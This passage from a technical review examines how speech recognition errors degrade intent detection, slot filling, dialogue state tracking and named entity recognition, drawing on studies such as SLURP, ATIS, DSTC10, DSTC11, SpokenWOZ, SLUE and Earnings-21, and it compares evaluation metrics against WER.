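For the word "leicester", the classifier might assign 0.90 to city and 0.06 to the next most likely label, a margin of 0.84. If the recogniser outputs "lester" instead, the scores might be 0.50 and 0.40, a margin of 0.10. The change is 0.10 − 0.84 = −0.74, so the error has made this entity much harder to find. Because the classifier also uses neighbouring words, an error in one of them can lower the margin even when the name is recognised correctly.

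ATENE has two parts. For missed and mislabelled entities, the scorer averages the change in margin over the first and last word of every entity, which it locates in the ASR transcript by time and sound. For false entities, it finds the word in each stretch between entities that comes closest to being mistaken for one. If "not an entity" is still the most likely label for that word, the scorer sets the margin to 1, so a word counts only if an entity label has become the most likely. "Police" would count. The score is the average of the two parts multiplied by −100, so 0 means no harm and higher is worse.

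The test used 15 French radio and television programmes from the ETAPE evaluation, with about 116,000 words and 5,900 entities. Five recognisers had transcribed them, and a sixth transcript combined several recognisers' output. WER ranged from 22.3% to 36.7%. Seven entity recognition systems had then run on all six transcripts. For each system, the researchers ranked the transcripts by the entity errors it made on them, then used rank correlation to measure how well each metric reproduced that order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

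| Metric | Mean rank correlation with entity error |
|---|---|
| WER | 0.49 |
| Entity WER | 0.61 |
| ATENE, words only | 0.69 |
| ATENE, best version | 0.71 |

ATENE did better than WER for all seven systems and better than entity WER for six of them. But the test used only six transcripts, so moving a single transcript from first place to fourth is enough to cut a perfect correlation to 0.66. The researchers acknowledged this imprecision and averaged over programmes and systems to reduce it, but all the averages rest on the same six transcripts. ATENE's advantage over WER is probably real, while its advantage over entity WER is less certain. The test does not show whether either advantage holds for English or for short commands.

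Capital letters also caused a problem because only one recogniser produced them. When the classifier used capitals as a feature, it favoured that recogniser, and the mean correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.66. ATENE also needs labelled text from the right domain and the audio for alignment, which may be why WER remains the default.

In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Effect of ASR Tuning on Named Entity Recognition*, Ben Jannet, Galibert and colleagues (2017) tested whether ATENE was useful in practice by adjusting a recogniser's settings to minimise it. The entity error rate fell by more than 0.75 percentage points, even though WER rose in some cases. Tuning on the entity system's actual errors lowered the rate by more than 1 point. Developers who already have the understanding model are therefore better off running it, and using a proxy only when that is impossible or too slow.

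### Using language models to score transcripts

When a general language model processes the ASR transcript, there may be no fixed list of slots to score. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, instead measure how recognition errors affect the model's answers. One language model writes questions about the clean transcript. A second answers each question twice, once from the clean transcript and once from the ASR transcript. A third checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The answer error rate is the share of questions for which the two answers differ in meaning.

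Answer error rate doesn't follow WER closely. On one set of read sentences, a recogniser with a WER of 14.8% had a slightly higher answer error rate (24.8%) than one with a WER of 20.5% (23.9%). On audiobooks, seven recognisers with WERs between 2.8% and 8.7% had answer error rates between 25% and 30%.

The researchers suggest that recognisers of all sizes fail on the same rare words, which matter most to the answers. That may be part of the explanation, but fewer than three wrong words in a hundred seem unlikely to change a quarter of the answers. Some answers would probably differ even if the second model read the clean transcript twice. The study didn't include this control, so we can't tell how much of the 25% comes from the recogniser.

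Other proposals use a language model to judge the transcript directly. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models a French reference and two flawed transcripts, and asked which transcript was better. Where all the human annotators had agreed, GPT-4.1 made the same choice 94% of the time, and WER did so 63% of the time. WER scored the two transcripts equally in another 23% of cases. The comparison with WER overstates the advantage of using a language model, because comparing sentence vectors from an encoder model reached 90% with much less computation. The smallest language model tested scored 50%, which is no better than chance.

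*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) found that language models were good at choosing between two transcripts, but their severity grades for single transcripts correlated only moderately with continuous measures of meaning. People may also prefer a transcript that leads to an incorrect booking. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) recommends character error rate as the default, with a meaning-based score as a check, but leaves the link between human preference and performance on later tasks to future work.

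To measure the consequences of errors more directly, Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 patient utterances with their ASR versions and mark whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and how seriously. "There is some extra bleeding" and "there isn't some extra bleeding" differ by one word, but a clinician would treat them very differently. WER and the standard measures of meaning tracked the clinicians' labels poorly. A Gemini model with automatically optimised instructions matched the labels 90% of the time. This is higher than the 79% agreement between the clinicians before they settled their differences, but the team held out only 50 examples for testing, so different results on a few utterances would change the model's figure noticeably.

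Language model judges are slow and can be inconsistent. *LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025) uses a judge that assigns penalties to different kinds of error in Hindi and other Indian languages, and reports that its verdicts vary between runs, more so in languages with less training data. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) asks its judge only for a yes or no on whether the speaker's intent was preserved, and makes the answer more consistent by swapping the order of the texts and repeating the question.

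Lu and colleagues use a language model only to create training data, then train a small encoder model that always gives the same pair of texts the same score. The scale has three main levels: only the wording changed, the listener's understanding changed but the outcome did not, or the outcome changed. The worst error sets the level, and the number of errors adds at most a third of a point, so any number of harmless errors is still rated less severe than one wrong departure time. Risk-weighted scores for air traffic control use a similar idea.

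### Why one error level is not enough

Any single robustness score depends on how many errors the transcripts contain. Suppose model A scores 90 on clean text and loses half a point for each percentage point of WER, while model B scores 86 and loses a fifth of a point. At 10% WER, A leads by 85 to 84, but at 20%, B leads by 82 to 80. Plotting both models' scores against WER shows that they cross at about 13%, which a test at a single error rate would miss. A suits a team whose users speak in quiet offices, but a team whose users are in cars may need B.

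*Information Extraction from Broadcast News* has an early curve of this kind, for one entity tagger on American news.

| WER | F1 | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1 | 28.6% |
| 13.5% | 76.6 | 39.4% |
| 14.5% | 76.5 | 39.9% |
| 21.0% | 73.3 | 45.2% |
| 28.3% | 66.2 | 56.3% |

*Information Extraction from Broadcast News* describes the relation between WER and F1 as linear, as other researchers had found. F1 falls by about 0.6 points for each point of WER over the whole range, but the loss is nearer 0.5 up to 21% WER and almost 1 at the highest error rates. Errors may start to compound once enough of the context is wrong. The steeper loss could equally come from differences between recognisers, because each row with errors comes from a different one, and the French broadcasts showed that two recognisers with nearly equal WER can do very different amounts of damage. Running one recogniser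 on the same recordings with noise added in steps would rule out that explanation, though the curve would then describe only that recogniser and that kind of noise.

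## How much do intent detection and slot filling lose on real speech?

When people read commands aloud, recognition errors typically lower a pipeline's intent accuracy by 2 to 11 points and its slot F1 by 8 to 20 points. The slot figures come from only two English corpora, one of home-assistant commands and one of flight enquiries. Losses in conversations look larger, partly because the usual score for a conversation is much stricter.

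### Commands to a home assistant

For SLURP, Bastianelli and colleagues had 177 people read commands from a tablet in rooms that sounded like an ordinary home or office. The speakers sat, stood or walked about, and sometimes faced away from the microphones. At least 44% were not native English speakers. The test set has 13,078 recordings of 2,974 sentences.

The team compared two understanding models, HerMiT and SF-ID, both based on recurrent networks. The three recognisers were Google's cloud service as of May 2020, a research system trained on public speech collections, and the same system adapted to SLURP's recordings. The table shows accuracy for intents and, for slots, exact F1 against what was said.

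| Input | WER | HerMiT intents | HerMiT slots | SF-ID intents | SF-ID slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 0% | 84.8 | 78.2 | 82.3 | 69.9 |
| Research system, adapted | 16.2% | 78.3 | 64.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Research system | 17.3% | 76.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 60.2 |
| Google, 2020 | 24.7% | 73.4 | 58.0 | 72.1 | 56.5 |

HerMiT loses roughly twice as much on slots as on intents. The two losses are closer for SF-ID, which is much weaker on slots to begin with.

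Later work on SLURP doesn't always allow the same comparison. *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection* (2026) reports final scores only on reference transcripts and uses Whisper's transcripts only to study an intermediate retrieval step. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) uses Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the recordings and a small Gemini model to choose one of 77 intents. Background noise at an SNR of about 10 dB changed the chosen intent in 13.5% of cases, and simulated echo changed it in 83.6%. These figures measure how often the choice changed, not how often it was wrong, so some changes may have been improvements.

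The same paper gives Whisper a WER of 50.7% on SLURP before any noise is added, twice the error rate of Google's 2020 system. It attributes this to the difficulty of spontaneous speech, but SLURP's speakers were reading. Formatting is a more likely cause. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Whisper transcribes a noisy recording of "is it going to rain on monday" as "Is it going straight on Monday?" That is two errors in seven words, or 29%. Counting the capital in "Is" and the question mark after "Monday" as errors raises the total to four, or 57%. SLURP's sentences average about seven words, so one capital and one punctuation mark per sentence could add almost 30 points to the WER even if Whisper recognized every word correctly.

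### Flight enquiries

ATIS has been the usual dataset for measuring intent detection on ASR transcripts. Huang and Chen's loss of about 3 points, at a WER near 16%, is towards the low end. In *Spoken Language Intent Detection using Confusion2Vec*, Shivakumar, Yang and Georgiou (2019) trained seven intent models on clean text and used a recogniser trained on telephone conversations, which had a WER of 18.5%. The models' error rates were 1.8% to 2.7% on clean transcripts and 6.4% to 10.8% on ASR transcripts, so the gap between the lowest and highest error rates grew from 0.9 to 4.4 points.

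Fewer of these studies measure slot filling. Liu and Lane (2016), in *Joint Online Spoken Language Understanding and Language Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, scored both tasks after mixing background noise into the ATIS recordings at an average SNR of 9.8 dB. At a WER of 12.6%, intent error rose by 2.9 points to 4.4% and slot F1 fell by 7.8 points to 86.9. They could find the audio for only 518 of the 893 test utterances, so the clean and noisy scores don't cover the same set. The two clean baselines also appear to come from different variants of the model. Both losses are therefore approximate, but slot filling still seems to lose more than intent detection.

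### Twelve other languages

Lee, Calapodescu and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test beyond English in *Speech-MASSIVE*. They paid native speakers of twelve languages to read existing translations of SLURP's sentences aloud. Each language has 2,974 test recordings, from 30 to 151 speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of about 9% on Spanish and Russian but 34% on Arabic. Some of these errors are only differences in how the transcripts write numbers.

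With an understanding model trained on all twelve languages, intent accuracy fell by less than 2 points for German, Russian and Spanish. For French, it fell from 87.4% to 84.7%. The drop was most noticeable in Arabic, Hungarian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, where recognition was worse. In every language, though, the fully trained model did better on ASR transcripts than a model trained mostly or entirely on English did on clean ones, so a team adding a new language would gain more from labelled examples than from a perfect recogniser. The paper reports only intent scores but says that slot scores follow a similar trend.

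### Do intents lose less than slots?

SLURP and the ATIS study by Liu and Lane each report intent and slot losses for the same model and recogniser. The last two columns of the table below show the error on ASR transcripts divided by the error on clean ones, where slot error is 100 minus F1.

| Corpus and model | WER | Intent loss (points) | Slot loss (points) | Intent errors multiplied by | Slot errors multiplied by |
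|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP, HerMiT | 16.2% | 6.5 | 14.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| SLURP, HerMiT | 17.3% | 8.2 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| SLURP, HerMiT | 24.7% | 11.4 | 20.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| SLURP, SF-ID | 17.3% | 6.4 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| SLURP, SF-ID | 24.7% | 10.2 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ATIS, Liu and Lane | 12.6% | 2.9 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Slot filling loses more points than intent detection in all six rows. Intent errors increase more in three of them, relative to the errors the model already made. Points better indicate how many extra requests will fail, so the usual claim that slot filling suffers more holds in the sense that matters to a user. But intent detection loses fewer points partly because it starts with fewer errors, particularly on ATIS.

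SmartLights, a small set of spoken commands for controlling lamps, is an exception to the idea that intents survive recognition errors. Huang and Chen found that their ELMo model's intent accuracy fell from 97.0% to 64.5% with the microphone close to the speaker (46% WER), and to 44.5% with it further away (71% WER). There were only six intents, but all of them concerned lights, so one wrong word may be enough to change the intent. The study has no slot scores for these recordings, so we can't tell whether slots would have survived any better.

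### Tracking a conversation

Commands like these stand alone, but people usually book a table over several turns. Dialogue state tracking is the task of recording everything the user has asked for so far. The record, or state, is a list of slots and values that the tracker updates after each turn.

The standard score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every value in the state is correct. An early mistake therefore counts again at every later turn until something corrects it:

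| Turn | User says | Tracked state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a table in leicester | city: lester | Wrong |
| 2 | for three people | city: lester; party size: three | Wrong |
| 3 | at thirteen forty five | city: lester; party size: three; time: 13:45 | Wrong |

The recogniser made only one mistake and the tracker has two of the three details right, but the joint goal accuracy is zero. If the recogniser had misrecognised the time instead, the first two turns would have counted as correct and the score would have been 67%.

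Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues (2023), in *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn*, measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from recognition errors in earlier turns. Giving a tracker the ASR transcript of the current user turn but clean transcripts of all the previous ones raised joint goal accuracy from 34.0% to 40.1%.

A good tracker can also have a low joint goal accuracy. The best system in the DSTC10 challenge, described below, had an F1 of 91 on individual values but a joint goal accuracy of only 46%. Joint goal accuracy is therefore not comparable with the slot F1 of a single-command corpus.

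The measure is fairly realistic for a service that acts on the whole state, since a booking in the wrong city is useless even if the time is right. It's less realistic about what happens after an error, because these tests replay recorded dialogues and the user can't hear the system say "Lester" and object. The replay can also help the tracker, because the recorded agent is a human who usually understood the user. In one recorded call, the recogniser turned a restaurant's name into "bangkok cutting", and the agent's next words were "Bangkok city, okay". A tracker that reads both sides of the conversation gets the right name from the agent, but a live system would have had only the faulty transcript.

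*Encoding Word Confusion Networks with Recurrent Neural Networks for Dialog State Tracking* (2017) used the older DSTC2 data, which consists of calls to an automated restaurant service. It scored users' goals, such as the type of food, separately from their requests, such as asking for a phone number. The score for goals fell from 78.3% on manual transcripts to 63.8% with a recogniser that got 29% of the words wrong, while the score for requests fell from 98.7% to 97.5%. Requests resemble intents, in that the system chooses from a short list of things a caller might want to know. They are also easier to score well on because they are judged turn by turn, while mistakes in the goals accumulate.

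### Wrong words or spoken style?

When people speak, they hesitate, restart and correct themselves, and they phrase things less compactly than in writing. A model trained on written text may fail on these features even when the transcript is perfect. Scoring the model on a human transcript of the same speech separates these failures from those caused by recognition errors, because the transcript keeps the speaker's phrasing but not the recogniser's errors.

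In *How Robust R U?*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this with the data they released for DSTC10, the tenth round of a public challenge on dialogue systems. The data contains 107 conversations, about four hours of speech, in which one person played a visitor asking about San Francisco and another played the agent. The recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, had a WER of 24% on the visitors' turns. The tracker, TripPy, is built on BERT and was trained on MultiWOZ, whose written dialogues are set in Cambridge.

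On written MultiWOZ, TripPy's joint goal accuracy was 54.3%. On the spoken data it was 0.43%, which is about four turns out of 936. The scores for individual values say more about the cause:

| Test data | F1 on slot values |
|---|---|
| Written MultiWOZ | 90.8 |
| Spoken DSTC10, manual transcripts | 48.6 |
| Spoken DSTC10, ASR transcripts | 43.2 |

Recognition errors account for 5.4 of the 47.6 points lost, or about 11%. The other 42 points come from everything else that changed, including the spoken style and the city.

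The change of city could explain much of the loss. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, replaced the place names, hotels, restaurants and times in MultiWOZ's written test dialogues with new ones. One tracker's joint goal accuracy fell from 55.4% to 20.8%, even though the input was still text. The tracker had memorised values from its training data. Given "i want to go to new york", it returned Cambridge as the destination.

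The 11% is also misleadingly small, because a model that already does badly on written text has few correct answers to lose. The smallest version of Soltau and colleagues' tracker, D3ST, scored 22.0% on written text with new names and 17.0% when people spoke the requests, a loss of 5 points. After training on written dialogues with a much wider range of names, the same model scored 41.6% on text and 22.8% on speech, a loss of almost 19 points with the same recordings and recogniser.

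Tian, Huang and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *TOD-DA* that the DSTC10 baseline was failing because it lacked suitable training. They generated a large set of training dialogues using the San Francisco database, with simulated hesitations and recognition errors, and raised joint goal accuracy on the final test set from 0.39% to 46.2%. In an example they give, the manual transcript has punctuation and omits the "uh" sounds that appear in the ASR transcript. If the transcripts that Kim and colleagues scored were tidied in the same way, hesitations caused some of the loss they attributed to recognition errors.

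### Reading aloud and paraphrasing

The speech track of DSTC11 gives a cleaner comparison because the dialogues and correct answers stay the same. Soltau and colleagues had crowd workers read the user's side of MultiWOZ aloud, and had workers paraphrase it aloud, keeping the names and times. They also made a version with a synthetic voice. All versions used the new names. The table gives joint goal accuracy for the largest D3ST model (11 billion parameters), trained on written dialogues with varied names.

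| User input | Baseline recogniser | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Synthetic voice | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| People reading aloud | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| People paraphrasing aloud | 26.1 | 30.9 |

Reading aloud lowers the score by 25 points with the baseline recogniser (13.0% WER on this speech) and by 20 points with Whisper (8.9% WER). Paraphrasing lowers it by less than 2 more points, so transcription accounts for nearly all of the loss here.

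That result doesn't show that spoken style is harmless in general. The organisers caution that self-corrections were less common in these recordings than in natural speech, and the workers were paraphrasing a written request they could see. The workers also transcribed their own paraphrases, but the paper reports no scores on those transcripts, so the effect of the wording can only be inferred from the difference between two noisy conditions.

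Formatting differences, which a few rules can fix, also cause some of the loss from transcription. Druart and colleagues ran Whisper on the recordings of people reading aloud and passed the text to T5-small, a much smaller tracker. Joint goal accuracy on the test set was 26.5%, compared with 47.5% on clean text. Rewriting Whisper's output to follow MultiWOZ's conventions for times and spelling raised accuracy to 30.4%, closing about a fifth of the gap.

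These studies mostly do not measure the effect of hesitations and repairs. DSTC10 includes them but also changes the city, so the two effects cannot be separated. DSTC11 keeps the city fixed but has few hesitations or repairs. A direct test would score one tracker on two human transcripts of the same spontaneous speech, one verbatim and one with the hesitations and abandoned words removed.

### Names lose most, closed lists least

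Druart and colleagues also broke the loss down by type of slot, using the development recordings and an improved version of their tracker. Precision fell by about 18% for slots with an open-ended set of values, such as hotel names and train destinations, and by 10% for times. It fell by only 1% for slots with a closed list of values, such as a price range. Without the improvements, joint goal accuracy fell from 50.4% to 27.7%, but the accuracy of deciding which slots the user had mentioned fell only from 65.7% to 63.2%, so the added errors were mostly wrong values, such as the wrong hotel name, rather than missed slots.

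This suggests that the loss depends more on how many values the model has to choose from than on whether it is predicting an intent or a slot. Intents survive fairly well because the model picks from a fixed list, and a slot with a short fixed list can survive just as well. "Cheap" is one of only a few price ranges, so the model may still recover it from a garbled transcript, while a hotel name could be almost anything. Developers can use this by restricting a slot to a fixed list wherever possible, for instance by matching a station name against the stations that exist.

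A result from DSTC10 does not fit this pattern well. The challenge included a yes-or-no decision about whether a question needed information from outside the booking database. Kim and colleagues found that recognition errors damaged this decision more than they damaged state tracking. The comparison is weak because their tracker was already failing on clean transcripts, but having few possible answers evidently does not guarantee that a task is robust to recognition errors.

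### Natural phone calls

*SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the conversational sets and the closest to real use. It contains 249 hours of recordings from 5,700 phone calls between 250 people from Canada, Singapore, China and South Africa. The callers had tasks to complete but no script. They gave long ID numbers a few digits at a time, corrected themselves, and asked for a table for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which the tracker has to convert to a party size of five.

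The SPACE model had a joint goal accuracy of 57.5% on written MultiWOZ but only 22.7% on SpokenWOZ. Recognition errors can't be isolated as the cause of this drop, because SpokenWOZ has no clean transcript of the callers on which to score the same model. The annotators transcribed the agents' speech by hand but deliberately left the callers' speech as the recogniser produced it. The reported WER of 6.1% also covers only the agents. Excluding details that callers spread over several turns raised SPACE's score to 27.0%, so at least 4 points of the drop have to do with how people give information over the phone.

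Newer systems use language models that take audio directly. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) reached 42.2%, and *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) reached 43.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best system in the original paper. The improvement doesn't carry over well to other conversations. A model trained on SpokenWOZ's speech scored 42.6% there but 16.6% on the spoken version of MultiWOZ, which has different place names.

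### Old recognisers, careful speakers

Most of the paired scores in this section come from recognisers with WERs between 12% and 25%. Current systems do better on clear speech, so the losses on SLURP and ATIS probably overstate those of a new product used in a quiet room. Better recognition gives only limited help with unfamiliar names. When Druart and colleagues compared three recognisers with the same tracker, cutting the WER from 16.4% to 8.0% raised joint goal accuracy from 23.9% to 29.3%, still far below the 50.4% the tracker reached on clean transcripts.

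Other features of the recordings, by contrast, make them easier to transcribe. Apart from the callers in ATIS, DSTC2, DSTC10 and SpokenWOZ, most of the speakers were reading, which is easier to recognise. Bastianelli and colleagues also removed speech that their recogniser could not align with the prompt, and Soltau and colleagues discarded recordings in which their recogniser missed too many words. These checks remove broken files, but also some of the people whose speech is hardest to recognise. Accents get little attention even where the speakers are varied. SLURP has many non-native speakers, but the published scores pool them with everyone else, so they don't show whether the loss is similar across groups or mostly in one.

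## How much does named entity recognition lose on speech transcripts?

On American broadcast news in the late 1990s, entity taggers lost about 0.7 points of F1 for each percentage point of WER. In a stricter test on speeches in the European Parliament, they lost 1 to 1.8 points for each point of WER. Taggers trained on written text can lose far more on speech, but part of that loss comes from missing capitals, unfamiliar subject matter and labels that follow different rules.

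### Broadcast news in the 1990s

In 1998, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an evaluation called Hub-4, in which recognisers transcribed three hours of news. Taggers then searched the transcripts for people, places, organisations, dates, times, sums of money and percentages. For *Named Entity Extraction from Noisy Input*, Miller, Boisen and colleagues (2000) ran their tagger, IdentiFinder, on the output of every recogniser in the evaluation. IdentiFinder was a hidden Markov model that chose each word's label using statistics about which words and labels tend to follow one another.

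*Information Extraction from Broadcast News* reports that IdentiFinder's F1 fell from 90.6 on the human transcript to 70.3 on the worst of three sample ASR transcripts, which had a WER of 28.3%. The results closely fitted a straight line, with F1 falling 0.7 points for each point of WER, and two rival taggers lost F1 at about the same rate. When Miller and colleagues extended their line back to a WER of zero, it was slightly above the actual score on clean text, so the first few errors may reduce F1 less than later ones.

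They repeated the test on newspaper articles that they had printed, scanned and converted back to text. F1 fell from 95.3 on the original text to 82.5 when the scanning software got 19.1% of the words wrong, and the fitted slope was 0.6. The loss per wrong word was similar to that for speech, even though scanning software confuses letters that look alike and speech recognisers confuse words that sound alike. For a tagger this simple, the number of wrong words seems to matter more than what caused the errors.

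The slope of 0.7 understates the loss for anyone who needs the exact name, because Hub-4 gave partial credit for a correctly tagged name even when a word in it was misrecognised.

Improvements to the tagger also helped less on ASR transcripts. Doubling the training data raised F1 by 1.8 points on clean transcripts but by only 1.5 at a WER of 15%. Adding lists of known names raised it by 1.0 point on clean transcripts and 0.3 at the same WER. Miller and colleagues suggest that the extra data mostly taught the tagger rare names, which a recogniser is least likely to output.

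Recognisers of that period could output only words on a fixed list, typically of about 60,000 words. With a list of that size, 10.6% of the names of people in the news data contained a word the recogniser could not produce, compared with 2.5% of the names of places and 1.8% of the names of organisations. The team attributed only about 15% of the combined system's errors to missing words, though. Current recognisers can spell out a name they have never seen, but this removes only the errors caused by missing words.

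### The cost of missing capitals and punctuation

The Hub-4 recognisers wrote everything in capitals with almost no punctuation. To measure how much this lowered the tagger's accuracy, Miller and colleagues took human transcripts of news and removed the capitalisation, the punctuation or both. They trained and tested a separate version of the tagger on each format. The table shows the F1 score for each format, with no recognition errors in any of the text.

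| | Normal capitals | All capitals |
|---|---|---|
| With punctuation | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Without punctuation | 91.0 | 89.0 |

Losing both cost 3.4 points, about as much as five points of WER on the slope above.

The loss can be much larger when a tagger trained on normally formatted text is given text without formatting. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vietnamese Named Entity Recognition from Speech*, had four people read a Vietnamese test set aloud, producing more than 26 hours of audio. Their recogniser was accurate, with a WER of 6.57%, but its output was in lower case without punctuation. They also trained a model to restore capitals, commas and full stops before tagging.

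| Input to the tagger | F1 as received | F1 after restoring format |
|---|---|---|
| Clean transcript, normal format | 90.2 | not needed |
| Clean transcript, format removed | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| ASR transcript | 63.2 | 67.1 |

F1 fell by 27 points in total, of which 14.8 came from removing the formatting and 12.2 from wrong words. Comparing only the first and last rows does not separate these two effects, so it would overstate the loss caused by recognition errors.

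The two studies used different languages and models, but training probably explains why IdentiFinder lost 3.4 points and the Vietnamese tagger lost 14.8. The Vietnamese tagger had learned to rely on capitals, which IdentiFinder had learned to do without. Nguyen and Yu cite a similar case from 1998, in which a tagger trained on written text lost 20 points of F1 on transcribed speech. A short program can remedy this by stripping capitals and punctuation from labelled text before training, though doing so matters less when the speech recogniser adds both reliably.

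### Speeches in the European Parliament

Pretrained encoder models replaced taggers like IdentiFinder. For the *SLUE* benchmark, Shon, Pasad and colleagues (2021) added entity labels to English recordings from the European Parliament. The test set has 1,842 utterances, about five hours of speech, and seven entity types, including places, organisations, people and laws. They tagged entities with one such model, DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 utterances from the same source.

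The team transcribed the speeches with a small and a large version of the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser, each with and without a language model built from counts of short word sequences in a collection of talks. In the table, F1 counts an entity as correct only if both its words and its type match what was said, while label-F1 checks only the type.

| Input | WER | F1 | Label-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcript | 0% | 81.4 | 85.7 |
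| Large recogniser, language model | 9.3% | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Small recogniser, language model | 12.3% | 69.2 | 79.8 |
| Large recogniser alone | 12.1% | 59.7 | 78.8 |
| Small recogniser alone | 18.4% | 49.5 | 74.2 |

With the best recogniser, F1 fell by 9.6 points but label-F1 fell by only 3.5. DeBERTa usually still detected that the speaker had named a place or a law, but the words it extracted were wrong more often.

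The recognisers in the two middle rows have almost the same WER, yet their F1 differs by 9.5 points and their label-F1 by one, so WER alone is a poor predictor of F1. The difference is probably due to spelling. A wav2vec recogniser without a language model writes letter by letter and can produce misspellings that are not real words, and a name with one wrong letter counts as entirely wrong. The language model pulls the output towards real words, which helps with well-known names such as those of countries but could do harm with a name that is missing from its table.

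Disagreement between annotators limits what the score on clean text can show. When other annotators relabelled the test set, their labels matched the original ones with an F1 of 0.79, slightly below DeBERTa's 0.81. Most of the disagreements were about whether a phrase was an entity or where it ended. DeBERTa had apparently learned the first annotators' habits, and many of its remaining errors on clean text may be matters of opinion. Annotators agreed more in the news evaluations, where *Information Extraction from Broadcast News* reports agreement of 97% to 98%.

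### Telephone conversations and earnings calls

Members of the European Parliament often read from prepared texts. In *Why Aren't We NER Yet?*, Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues (2023) studied conversation instead. They concluded that current taggers are "inherently incapable" of handling it, even when the speech recogniser makes no mistakes.

They trained RoBERTa-large on OntoNotes, a collection of news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and web text labelled with 18 entity types. They then tested it on clean transcripts from three sources: a held-out part of OntoNotes; Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations; and 44 calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, released in *Earnings-21* (Del Rio, Delworth and colleagues, 2021). All the transcripts had correct capitals and punctuation.

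| Entity type | OntoNotes | Switchboard | Earnings-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Organisation | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Country, city or state | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Date | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Money | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Ordinal ("first", "second") | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Overall F1, as reported | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

To study recognition errors as well, Szymański and colleagues paired each of the three types of recogniser error with each of three types of tagger error. The tagger can omit an entity, give it the wrong type, or hallucinate an entity where there is none. Most of the examples below come from the earnings calls.

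| Recogniser | Tagger omits the entity | Tagger replaces the type | Tagger hallucinates an entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | "second quarter twenty twenty" gets no tag | "twenty nineteen" is tagged as a number, not a date | "mid teens" is tagged as a number |
| Substitution | "shuang liu" becomes "strong will" | "mexico" becomes "mexican", a nationality | "now" becomes "tina", a person |
| Insertion | "see nexstar's" becomes "sing next cars" | The company "jj bistricer" becomes "jj best research", a person | "perishables" becomes "paris rivers", with Paris as a place |
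| Deletion | "s m e" becomes "s m" | Cannot happen to a whole entity | "good more lean work" becomes "good morning work", with a time |

The tagger can also produce partial matches, where it gets some words of an entity right and misses or mislabels the rest. A booking system might fill a slot from such a match without detecting that the value is incomplete.

The team then counted each combination on Earnings-21, using Microsoft's recogniser because it had the lowest WER on these calls (15.8%). The table's columns refer to errors inside the entity, and its last row adds up the four rows of tagging errors.

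| Tagger's result | No ASR error | Insertion | Substitution | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11,408 | 64 | 1,008 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | 1,039 | 784 | 958 | 200 |
| Omitted | 3,607 | 47 | 2,649 | 709 |
| Replaced | 1,383 | 6 | 509 | 0 |
| Partly right | 777 | 42 | 289 | 324 |
| All errors | 6,806 | 879 | 4,405 | 1,233 |

Of the tagger's 13,323 errors, 6,806 (51%) occurred where the recogniser had transcribed the words correctly. The true share may be a little higher, because an entity with two kinds of recognition error is counted twice. The tagger was correct in 63% of cases without a recognition error, 19% of those with a substitution and 7% of those with an insertion.

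The result for deletions is zero because an entity that has lost a word can never count as a full match, however well the tagger labels the remaining words. "Correct" refers only to the tags. When the recogniser wrote "dominic macklin" for "dominic macklon", the tagger marked a person and got full credit. Most of the 1,072 correct entities in the insertion and substitution columns would be wrong if they were scored against what was said, so recognition errors do more harm than the table shows.

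### Is speech itself to blame?

The order of the scores on clean transcripts doesn't fit the explanation that taggers can't handle spontaneous speech, although the fall from 0.83 to 0.37 is the main evidence for it. Switchboard is real conversation, so it should have the lowest score if spontaneity were the main problem. Instead, it scores 14 points higher than Earnings-21, whose earnings calls Szymański and colleagues themselves say sound heavily scripted.

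The subject matter is a more likely cause. Earnings calls are full of the names of small companies, drugs and products, few of which will appear in the training data of a tagger trained mostly on news. These names would cause the same difficulty in a written company report.

The labels also follow different rules. The documentation for *Earnings 21* lists six classes that OntoNotes lacks, including years, abbreviations and contractions. Its example labels "2020" as a year, a number and part of a date, and the "morning" in "Good morning" as a time. A tagger trained on OntoNotes would probably be marked wrong on both, even if it followed the OntoNotes rules correctly. According to Del Rio and colleagues, automatic taggers proposed the labels and people then reviewed them, so some of the taggers' tendencies may remain in the reference labels.

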